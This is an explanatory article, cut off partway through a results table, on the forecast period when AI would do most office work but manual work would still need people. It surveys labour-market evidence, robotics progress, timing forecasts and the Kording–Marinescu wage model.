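# Between the automation of office work and full automation: social conflict, news control and political instability

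## What is the period between office automation and full automation?

The period between office automation and full automation is a forecast stage in which artificial intelligence would do most office work while much manual and in-person work would still need people. Office work, also called knowledge work or white-collar work, is work that a person can do entirely at a computer, such as writing software, drafting contracts or keeping accounts. Manual work requires a person to be physically present, and includes skilled trades, care, cleaning and policing. The period would end with full automation, when machines can do nearly all work, including manual work, more cheaply than people.

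Interest in this period comes largely from forecasts about office jobs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested more than once that AI will automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would match people on most professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months. Newport, who reports both forecasts, adds that some AI leaders have since backed away from such predictions. Also in February, the small research firm Citrini caused a panic in financial markets with a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. The worry, partly economic and partly political, is that a country may face unrest, controlled news and failing institutions if its lawyers and programmers lose their jobs while its plumbers and nurses keep theirs.

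### Why office work may go first

People usually expect this order because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than movement in messy places. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent.

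Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made this argument more precise. A skill should be hard for machines to match if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped an animal to survive and breed, because strong natural selection has then had a long time to improve it. Sight and muscle control meet both conditions, unlike language and mathematics. People underestimate how hard muscle control is because nearly everyone is very good at it, and a skill that varies little from person to person looks easy. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over software engineering, digital art and the abstract parts of science before car repair, plumbing or surgery. Software has fitted that order so far. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software engineering as the profession where AI capabilities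 are furthest along, though their conclusion about jobs is reassuring.

Messy conditions are a bigger obstacle for robots than movement itself. In August 2026 humanoid robots beat human records in the 100 metres, the 1,500 metres and the high jump, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026), an article on their trouble getting into factories. A running track is flat and predictable, but cloth is harder to handle. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric as a demanding test of dexterity, since too much force distorts the material and too little fails to grip it.

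In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices, so the tasks they do study are bound to seem to fit the paradox. He suggests that feedback may matter more than evolution. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get a prompt, accurate verdict on each. If he is right, some office work could remain unautomated for a long time, and the paradox is a poor guide to future progress even though it describes progress so far fairly well.

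Office work is narrower than "cognitive" work, the category that AI is often said to threaten. Surgery and classroom teaching are cognitive, but they aren't office work because surgeons and teachers have to be physically present. Erdil notes that teachers and pharmacists generally work in person without needing much dexterity, while surgeons and plumbers need a great deal. Better robot hands would therefore threaten surgeons' jobs, but teachers' jobs would be at risk even without advances in robotics if schools decided that pupils could learn from a screen.

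To estimate how much work is purely computer-based, the research group Epoch AI had a language model label the tasks in a large US database of occupations. The group found that people could do about 34% of the tasks remotely, but that only about 13% of occupations had five most important tasks that could all be done remotely. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. Epoch AI suspects that the pandemic explains part of the difference because it lowered the standard for adequate remote work. A doctor's video call, for example, will do in an emergency. Such figures help to measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do. Exposure differs from displacement, which is the loss of a job, or of the chance of being hired, because a machine does the tasks. Most occupations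 mix computer-based tasks with other tasks, so an AI that could do everything on a screen would still leave many jobs only partly automated.

### Three accounts of the years between

In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht divides the future into two phases. In the first, AI outperforms people at some narrow kinds of task, and people move to work where it has no advantage. People are still needed to manage AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or do the parts of a job that the agents can't. Two effects reduce the harm to workers. When a task gets cheaper, customers may want so much more of it that the total demand for work rises, which economists call Jevons' paradox. Services that still depend on people also become more expensive relative to everything else, and the people who provide them earn more, which is known as Baumol's cost disease.

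The second phase begins when agents no longer need human help within a field and are good at so many fields that displaced workers have too few places to go. After that, employers hire people only while they are cheaper than agents, and computing keeps getting cheaper while wages can fall only so far. Leicht guesses at a delay of perhaps five years between the phases, because training AI for fuzzy kinds of work is expensive, software has difficulty acting in the physical world, and he expects a political backlash to preserve some jobs. His line between partial and complete automation doesn't quite match the line between office and manual work, so the interim period could straddle both phases. Agents might need no help with bookkeeping years before anyone builds a robot that can fit a boiler. He also expects steady employment in the first phase to look like proof that the pessimists were wrong,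 just as the second phase approaches.

Molly Kinder, who has written with colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, about AI and work, describes three "realities". Reality 1 is the present, with AI everywhere and the labour market mostly intact. In Reality 3, AI and robots do essentially everything. Reality 2, the "messy middle", lies between them, and she thinks Silicon Valley skips over it. She judges how far off Reality 3 is by picturing the people who work at an airport: pilots, gate agents facing angry passengers after a cancellation, baggage loaders, cooks, wheelchair attendants and the night crew unclogging toilets. She thinks some of those jobs may go within five or ten years, but probably not most. With hospitals, building sites and nursing homes included, Reality 2 could last years or possibly decades.

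Kinder expects those years to be hard because the losses would cluster in the best-paid and most coveted jobs. In her example, a professional who goes from $250,000 a year to a $50,000 service job loses four-fifths of their income, while a factory worker who went from $60,000 to $35,000 lost about two-fifths. In her account, the people who could work from home on a laptop during the pandemic are now the most exposed, and the nurses, cleaners and line cooks who had to go in are among the least exposed. This reversal also makes her doubt universal cash payments. She says all of this is reasoned from a mechanism and has not yet been measured.

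AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (June 2026) divides the transition into three stages. In the near term, AI resembles earlier automation but moves faster. Particular groups lose out, such as people early in their careers, and other jobs exist but may be out of reach or unattractive. In the medium term, AI completes streams of work from end to end, displacement broadens, a few very large firms may pull ahead, and taxes on wages bring in less. In the long term, machines can do most cognitive work and eventually manual work too, slowed mainly by the cost of robots. The stages may overlap from one industry to another.

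Estimates of the period's length range from about five years to decades, and AI Frontiers gives no dates. A simple formal model shows how uncertain any such estimate must be. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that machines can take over a kind of work once the world's computing power exceeds the computing needed to replace all the human hours spent on it. In its illustrative figures, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and total computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines can then take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap of roughly 80 years is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two computing requirements, divided by the growth rate. If computing power doubled every year instead, the same ratio would give a gap of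 about 23 years, and a ratio of one thousand would give ten. The calculation does not include the price of building robots.

Disagreement about how severe this period will be centers on whether new work will replace lost jobs. Leicht expects demand to absorb most people at first. Kinder accepts that this has happened in some industries but does not count on it. She imagines a law firm that keeps its partners but stops hiring the juniors who would have succeeded them. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) reduces the wider argument to how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy creates new jobs. Tawil's "alarmed" group, which includes Amodei and Suleyman, expects reliable AI soon and weak job creation. The "excited" trust job creation to keep up, and the "patient" expect AI to take longer.

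### Could there be no distinct period?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change work slowly. In the summary slides of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects of AI will come "over decades" and that everything about labour will change yet mostly stay the same. History partly supports this view. Electric power took forty years to replace steam in factories. Automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, yet the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s, as the economist Raghuram Rajan recalls in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (2026). If offices adopt AI at a similar pace, robots will have decades to catch up, and the automation of office work and physical work will merge into one long, fairly ordinary period of change.

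Narayanan and Kapoor find more recent support in software engineering, where AI is most capable and adoption has been exceptionally rapid. They see enough evidence there to reject the idea that mass job loss follows once AI passes some threshold of ability. This is strong evidence against a sudden start to the interim period but weaker evidence against a gradual one, since programmers are a single profession and demand for software may be able to grow much more than demand for tax returns. Despite his example of telephone operators, Rajan also takes the interim period seriously. In one of his scenarios, displaced office workers seek jobs as gardeners and waiters while plumbers and masons stay in work until robots improve, and unemployment is "large scale but not universal".

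The period could also vanish for the opposite reason, if robots take over physical work soon after AI takes over office work. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* warns against taking comfort in the supposed difficulty of robotics. Computer vision was once the standard example of a problem too hard for machines, until a breakthrough around 2012. Something similar may be happening in robotics. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of trials at tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Even the better version failed 44% of the trials, which would be too unreliable for a cleaning job.

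Factories hold a record five million industrial robots, but Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between these practical machines and the humanoids that get the headlines. Makers shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported by HumanoidMegaHub, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the latest growth. On this evidence, robots are not yet close behind office automation.

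Even so, people and tasks move between the two sorts of work. Kinder describes a laid-off semiconductor engineer who now drives for Uber and sees Waymo's driverless cars threaten that job as well. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise the harder chores, so some housework becomes work that a person does at a screen.

### The feared chain of events

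The fear that the interim period ends in upheaval rests on five links. Any of them can fail.

1. Jobs vanish. This fails if exposure never becomes displacement, either because cheaper services find more customers or because AI and people are complements, meaning two inputs of which each is worth more when there is more of the other.

2. People fall in status. They may instead find comparable posts, or pay in manual work may rise enough to cushion the drop. A fall across the whole workforce would show up in the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers and not to owners of capital. Among the educated the danger is what the scholar Peter Turchin calls elite overproduction: many more people who expect high positions than there are positions.

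3. They organise. Kinder thinks this likely, since professionals vote, know how to make themselves heard and live next door to the people who write the laws. Some may become a counter-elite, educated or wealthy people shut out of power who rally others against those who hold it. But people who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves and stay at home.

4. The state answers with concessions, force or news control. News control covers any deliberate restriction or shaping of what the public learns, whether by a government, an owner or a technology company. Its quieter form is media capture, a hold over news outlets through money, favours or ownership, without formal censorship. Early concessions could end the chain at this point.

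5. Institutions hold or break. Institutional breakdown means that a state can no longer collect taxes, keep order, hold accepted elections or provide basic services. Plenty of governments have come through severe unrest without it.

A long sequence of events is less likely than it seems. If each of five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%. At 80% per step, it would be about 33%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they ignore the possibility that later steps could happen without the earlier ones. Wage tax revenue could fall and strain public services without any protests, and a nervous government could tighten its control of the news before anyone had organised.

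## Has the period begun, and how long could it last?

AI does not yet do most office work, so strictly speaking the interim period has not begun. About 31.9 million Americans hold white-collar jobs, only 2% fewer than in the spring of 2023. But the rest of the economy has grown over that time, and employment is weakest among beginners in occupations whose tasks AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. The argument is mostly about the United States because the most detailed recent figures are American.

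### The missing office jobs

The largest recent estimate of lost office work comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published in November 2026 with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* extends the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present and compares it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the trend implies about 33.4 million jobs and that 31.9 million exist, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%.

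Less than half of the shortfall in white-collar jobs comes from an actual drop in employment, which has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 are jobs that employers would have had to add since then to keep white-collar employment on its earlier trend. The researchers conclude that the missing workers were mostly never hired, rather than laid off.

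The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how fast office employment is assumed to have grown without AI. Spread over the seven years since 2019, the shortfall is a little over 200,000 jobs a year, about 0.7% of white-collar employment. If office employment would have grown that much more slowly anyway, AI explains none of it. A shortage of workers might have slowed growth that much. Levanon (2026), the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, noted in slides from March that the working-age population had stopped growing and that immigration policy was having a major effect on the labour market. But a shortage can't be the full explanation, since other employers added 4.4 million workers. The workforce is also getting more educated, which should have produced more candidates for office jobs.

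The report's researchers offer two other explanations. Higher interest rates make expansion more expensive, and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic have since been cutting staff. April 2023 probably falls near the top of that hiring boom, so a count that begins there starts from an unusually high level. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that since late 2022 employment has fallen in finance and insurance, in the information industry, and in professional and business services, while the output of these industries, over 40% of the US economy, has kept growing. Companies with too many staff can cut some without producing less, so the pattern fits overhiring as well as automation. But overhiring becomes a weaker explanation as the decline enters its fourth year.

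Job advertisements show a similar pattern, though the change is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

### Layoffs blamed on AI, and jobs created by it

Counting layoffs gives a much smaller number. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes a job only if the company announced the cut and named AI as the reason, so it misses vacancies that managers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high in places, because companies in trouble may prefer to blame new technology. Goldman also tried to model the wider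 effect, and estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

Monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI swing too much to measure automation directly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, the fewest of the year. AI did not become less capable between those months. Andy Challenger of the firm has suggested that companies may be moving money from certain roles to AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Global investment in AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, so people could lose their jobs to this kind of budget cut well before any software replaced them.

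Goldman sees the clearest damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August it described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October it was warning in a memo of a spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins doubts that automation is the main cause, and cites a finding by the analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. That comparison is weak evidence, because the busiest people may be the most likely to try AI.

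Goldman found that people who do lose their jobs take about five weeks longer to find new ones, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). So older workers are less likely to lose their jobs but suffer more when they do, while younger workers have trouble getting hired at all.

AI also creates jobs, many of them on building sites. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in its June estimate. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026) estimates that AI has created around one million jobs in America. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes, the magazine judges this more than enough to offset layoffs and weaker back-office hiring.

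If the estimate is right, AI has so far increased the total number of jobs, but the new jobs have not necessarily gone to the people who lost work. A data centre needs electricians and steelworkers, and a copywriter can't become either in a few weeks. Construction work also ends when the building is finished, although Reece expects demand to last for years. At the start of an interim period, we would expect to see desk jobs shrinking while building sites hire, but for now the building boom depends on investment in AI and would end if that investment stopped.

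The labour market has weakened since The Economist wrote. Its article used August figures, which showed a gain of 162,000 jobs and an unemployment rate of 4.1%. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and government statisticians lowered their figures for September and October by a total of 78,000. Unemployment was still only 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Specialist contractors for non-residential building still added 8,800 jobs that month.

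### Beginners in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using ratings of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could speed up or take over. Then they compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

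Across all ages they found no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

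The details make AI a plausible cause. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. The losses cluster in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. The researchers drew this distinction from records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. They also found that young people lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge written down in textbooks and procedures, which is most of what a junior accountant knows, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

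Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has a simpler explanation (Fortune, 2026). He says companies are hiring and firing few people, and beginners always suffer most in such a market. This explains a poor year for graduates in general, but it doesn't readily explain why young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs over the same years. Remote work is another possible explanation, since beginners are harder to train from a distance, but the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allow for remote work or interest rates, or leave out technology firms.

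Their study doesn't establish that AI is the cause, and they don't claim that it does. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, add that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. The direction of the finding is therefore more certain than the 19% figure.

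*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a 2025 study by the Brookings Institution and the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, used a broader test. It compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's launch with the pace in earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet, and found that the recent change was only slightly faster. This is good evidence against a general upheaval by 2025, but young people in exposed occupations are too small a share of the workforce to alter the national mix much, so both studies can be right.

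Later data show employment diverging slowly between occupations, with no collapse. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports from the same payroll records that in July 2026 employment was 0.1% higher than a year before in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 was down by 1.3%. Some of them are evidently going into physical work, since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), updated in October, shows that employment of home health aides has grown fastest in the youngest age group.

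### Why slower hiring hardly shows in unemployment

The Economist also notes that the gap between unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 and the overall rate is close to its lowest in decades. This can be consistent with the payroll study because the two measure different things. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job and have recently looked for one. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but becomes a home health aide counts as employed, and one who stays at university or stops looking for work counts as outside the labour force. Both have been displaced, but neither raises the unemployment rate.

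The numbers are also small compared with the US labour force of about 170 million people. If each of the 1.5 million missing office jobs had left someone unemployed, the unemployment rate would be less than one percentage point higher, and ordinary ups and downs in the economy can hide a change of that size.

Firms can shrink for years without dismissing anyone. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 office staff and 10% of them retire or leave each year. If it replaces only half of them, it will have about 860 after three years without announcing a layoff. Employers prefer to shrink this way because layoffs are expensive and damage morale. Parker Ross, chief economist at the insurer Arch Capital, calls layoffs a last resort in an article carried by Recruiting News Network, and adds that firms which struggled to find staff after the pandemic may be especially unwilling to let people go. Turnover figures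 for September fit this account. EPI's *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, reports that hiring rose slightly, layoffs fell slightly and new entrants were still struggling.

Low unemployment is therefore compatible with a substantial loss of office careers. It is also what one would see if AI were doing little harm, so the rate alone can't settle the matter. Hiring rates by age and occupation are a better early sign. (Who produces such figures, and who may interfere with them, is a political matter as well as a technical one.)

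### What AI can do at a desk

Employment data lag behind the technology. The ADP study stops in June 2026, before the strongest models now on sale came out in the autumn. A more direct test of how near the interim period is would be to give AI real office work and see whether a customer would accept the result.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, data analysis and game design. Each agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges then decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects that pass. The best agent in the first round scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's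 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

A rise from one project in forty to two in five within about a year is extremely fast, but it does not mean that AI can do 41% of office jobs. Freelance projects have a clear brief and a definite end, and the index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or being part of a team, which takes up much of the day in most offices. An agent that fails three times in five also needs someone to check everything it produces. Still, the index covers skilled work that took people hours or days, and this score makes it hard to argue that reliable AI for self-contained office projects is decades off.

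Adoption of AI is well behind its abilities. A Census Bureau survey that Goldman uses found that 25% of US workplaces use AI and another 28% expect to within six months. In computing and publishing, the share using it is above 60%. Job statistics mostly describe a period when a minority of workplaces used weaker models. They may look reassuring for some time after AI can do most of the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption implies. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) quotes the economist Noah Smith, who thinks AI will probably make some occupations obsolete but finds it "extremely hard" to name one so far.

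### How long will manual work need people?

On price alone, robots may be close to competing with people at manual work. 1X sells a home robot for $20,000. If it lasted five years and worked 2,000 hours a year, it would cost about $2 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision, and few people in rich countries work for that little.

Reliability is a much bigger problem. At the 56% success rate that Figure reported for household chores, a robot would complete three in a row only about 18% of the time, if each chore succeeded or failed independently. Someone would have to stay nearby to deal with the failures, so the robot would save no money.

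*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) explains why progress in robotics has been slow and why it might speed up. A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but nobody has a comparable record of how hands move and what they feel. Developers can train robots in simulation, but skills learned there often fail in real rooms (the "reality gap"). Newer systems take in camera images and a written instruction and predict the next movement, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Perlo and colleagues think this could produce a sudden jump in robotics like the one ChatGPT brought to text, though they note that suitable hardware is only slowly catching up with the software.

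Driverless taxis are further along than household robots, and show how the automation of manual work might go. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week in US cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Carscoops reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

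So a machine can be safer than people on average and still fail in ways that no human driver would, and regulators may take it off the road for those failures. Driving is also easier to automate than most manual work. Roads have markings and rules, one vehicle design can serve many cities, and the machine only has to avoid hitting things, whereas a plumber has to handle pipes and fittings in a different cramped space every day. Drivers may therefore lose their jobs years before plumbers do, and perhaps before some office workers, so manual work is likely to end one trade at a time.

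Meanwhile employers want more manual workers than they can find. Levanon's slides list a blue-collar labour shortage and also note that AI is starting to eliminate office jobs. KRDO's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) reports that a record shortage is projected while graduates are struggling. The consultancy McKinsey expects much of the job growth over the next decade to be in healthcare, construction and management. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs, or between 6 and 16 million depending on how fast employers automate.

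Shortages don't guarantee those people a job. McKinsey estimates that only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. McKinsey also puts more than 70% of declining employment in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, chiefly office support, sales and transport, whereas Kinder describes losses among the best-paid professionals. If McKinsey is right, the typical worker displaced in the next decade will be a clerk rather than a lawyer. But its forecast assumes fairly gradual automation, which looks less likely after the past year's rise in the Remote Labor Index.

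### Human hands, then robot factories

Estimates that manual work will need people for decades usually assume that robotics will improve at roughly its present pace. In *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that robotics would improve faster once AI could do the thinking, because automated researchers would design better robots and automated managers would run the factories that make them. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages.

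In the first stage, AI directs human physical labour, which becomes the scarce resource once AI can do the thinking. An AI could watch through a worker's headset or phone and explain each step, so that someone with little training could wire a building or service a machine. It could also plan the work of thousands of people at once, with fewer delays and mistakes. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Displaced office workers would be an obvious source of workers for these jobs.

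In the second stage, robots replace those hands. Factories staffed by robots make more robots, which build and staff more factories. By the essay's estimate, with existing physical technology and all the cognitive work automated, such a system could double about once a year, and then faster as designs improved. In the third stage, very small machines assemble products from tiny components and copy themselves within days or weeks. That stage is much more speculative, and the interim period would probably end before then.

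Reaching 100 million robots would take eleven annual doublings from 50,000 humanoids, about a year's production at the 2026 rate, or a little over four from the five million industrial robots now in factories. But most of those industrial robots are fixed arms that repeat a single movement, and they can't build or staff a new factory. So even on Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions, the robot stage could last around a decade, unless AI-directed human workers first built up the robot industry very quickly, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to happen.

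The argument has two weak points. First, a tenfold rise in output needs ten times as much useful material, or much less waste of it, and mines, power lines and building permits take years even with perfect planning. Second, following instructions is only part of a skilled trade. An apprentice who hears flawless instructions through an earpiece still has to learn how tight is tight enough, and payroll evidence suggests that employers value knowledge gained through practice. However, the first stage needs no advance in robotics. Drivers for delivery and ride-hailing apps already follow instructions on where to go and which route to take. Similar guidance could begin to spread to repairs, care or construction as soon as AI is good enough at seeing what a worker sees.

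If it did, manual work would still need people, but they might need far less training and experience. An employer who could put a newcomer to work in a week would depend less on experienced electricians, so tradespeople could lose some of their security before robots could replace them.

### Forecasts of timing

The most careful recent forecast covers only non-physical work. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), and in June it published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

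These dates are much later than Suleyman's twelve to eighteen months, but the milestones differ. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat very good professionals in every such occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate can delay the date by years. The interim period requires only that AI do most office work well enough for employers to choose it, which could happen long before 2047. The panel answered before the autumn's models appeared, and some members might now give earlier dates. The question leaves out plumbing, nursing and cleaning, so the answers can't be used to estimate when the period will end.

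The period's length depends on when office work is automated and when full automation follows, and both dates are uncertain. If AI takes over most office work only in the 2040s, robots will have had two more decades to improve, and the period may be brief or hard to notice. A long period requires office automation to come soon and robotics to stay difficult. The past year's results make early office automation more likely than it was. Household robots still fail at nearly half their chores, which suggests that robotics remains difficult, though Davidson and Hadshar would expect AI that had mastered office work to change that quickly. The evidence doesn't support an estimate narrower than a few years to a few decades.

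## What happens to wages when AI does office work but not manual work?

Office workers who lose their jobs in the interim period need other work, and much of what remains is physical. Cheap AI raises manual workers' pay by making their labour more valuable, but competition from the newcomers lowers it. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, built a model to compare these effects. With their baseline values, wages rise at first and then fall. With other plausible values, the later fall does not occur. The model also uses a single wage for everybody, so it can't show the difference between someone who was always a plumber and a lawyer who has to become one.

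### Intelligence saturation

Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist and Ioana Marinescu a labour economist, both at the University of Pennsylvania. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which is roughly office work, and a physical sector, which includes any job that people do in person, even arguing a case in court. They put about 30% of workers in the physical sector because that is the proportion who have to use their feet or legs on the job. Counting manual occupations instead would give 44%.

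The two sectors are complements. A restaurant needs both a cook and a recipe, and a brilliant recipe does little for a kitchen with only one cook. If physical resources stay fixed, each addition of intelligence adds less output than the one before, and total output approaches a ceiling. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Their article for general readers, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compares it to baseball, where even an infinitely clever batter would miss balls that are out of reach.

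The idea is stronger than some of the evidence cited for it. In a Danish study, chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time, but those chatbots were much less capable than the agents of late 2026, and slow adoption could also explain the small saving. The history of computing is better evidence. Processing power grew exponentially for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. Physical projects also take time, however good the plans are. Manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take 25.6 months to complete on average.

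### The model step by step

The model has three equations and a rule for how workers move. All three equations use a standard form in which the exponents determine how easily one input can replace another.

The first gives physical output, P. It depends on physical capital K (buildings, vehicles and tools) and on N, the share of all workers who do physical work:

P = [0.7 × K^(−0.67) + 0.3 × N^(−0.67)]^(−1/0.67)

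The exponent −0.67 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, which comes from estimates for American factories. Machines help physical workers but are poor replacements for them, so if labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to equipment, firms raise their ratio of equipment to labour by only about 6%.

The second gives intelligence output, I:

I = [a^0.45 × M^0.55 + (1 − a)^0.45 × (1 − N)^0.55]^(0.94/0.55)

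Here a is the share of intelligence tasks that AI does, M is the amount of AI, and 1 − N is the share of workers still in the sector. The elasticity between tasks is 2.2, so one intelligence task can substitute for another fairly easily. The 0.94 means that when all inputs double, output slightly less than doubles.

The third combines the two into the economy's total output, Y:

Y = [0.2 × P^(−0.67) + 0.8 × I^(−0.67)]^(−1/0.67)

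Nobody has measured how easily intelligence products can replace physical ones, so Kording and Marinescu reuse the elasticity of 0.6 between capital and labour. Their baseline sets physical capital at 1.38, AI at 9 and total labour at 1.

Finally, workers go wherever they earn more, and employers pay what one extra worker adds to output. When AI takes over more intelligence tasks, the people left in that sector share fewer tasks between them, and an extra person there adds less. Some of them leave for physical work until pay is equal in the two sectors. With the baseline values, the wage then reduces to a short formula:

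wage = 0.06 × (Y / N)^1.67

Automation raises total output Y, which pushes the wage up (the scale effect), and raises the number of physical workers N, which pushes it down (the reallocation effect). For example, AI may help a restaurant buy food and find customers, so that each hour of a cook's work brings in more money. But if former copywriters apply for kitchen jobs, the restaurant can fill those jobs at lower pay. Wages rise as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce.

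### A worked example

The results below come from solving the model's equations at five levels of automation. They are not a forecast, and the units for wages and output are arbitrary.

| Intelligence tasks done by AI | Wage | Output | Workers in physical work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.75 | 18% | 86% |
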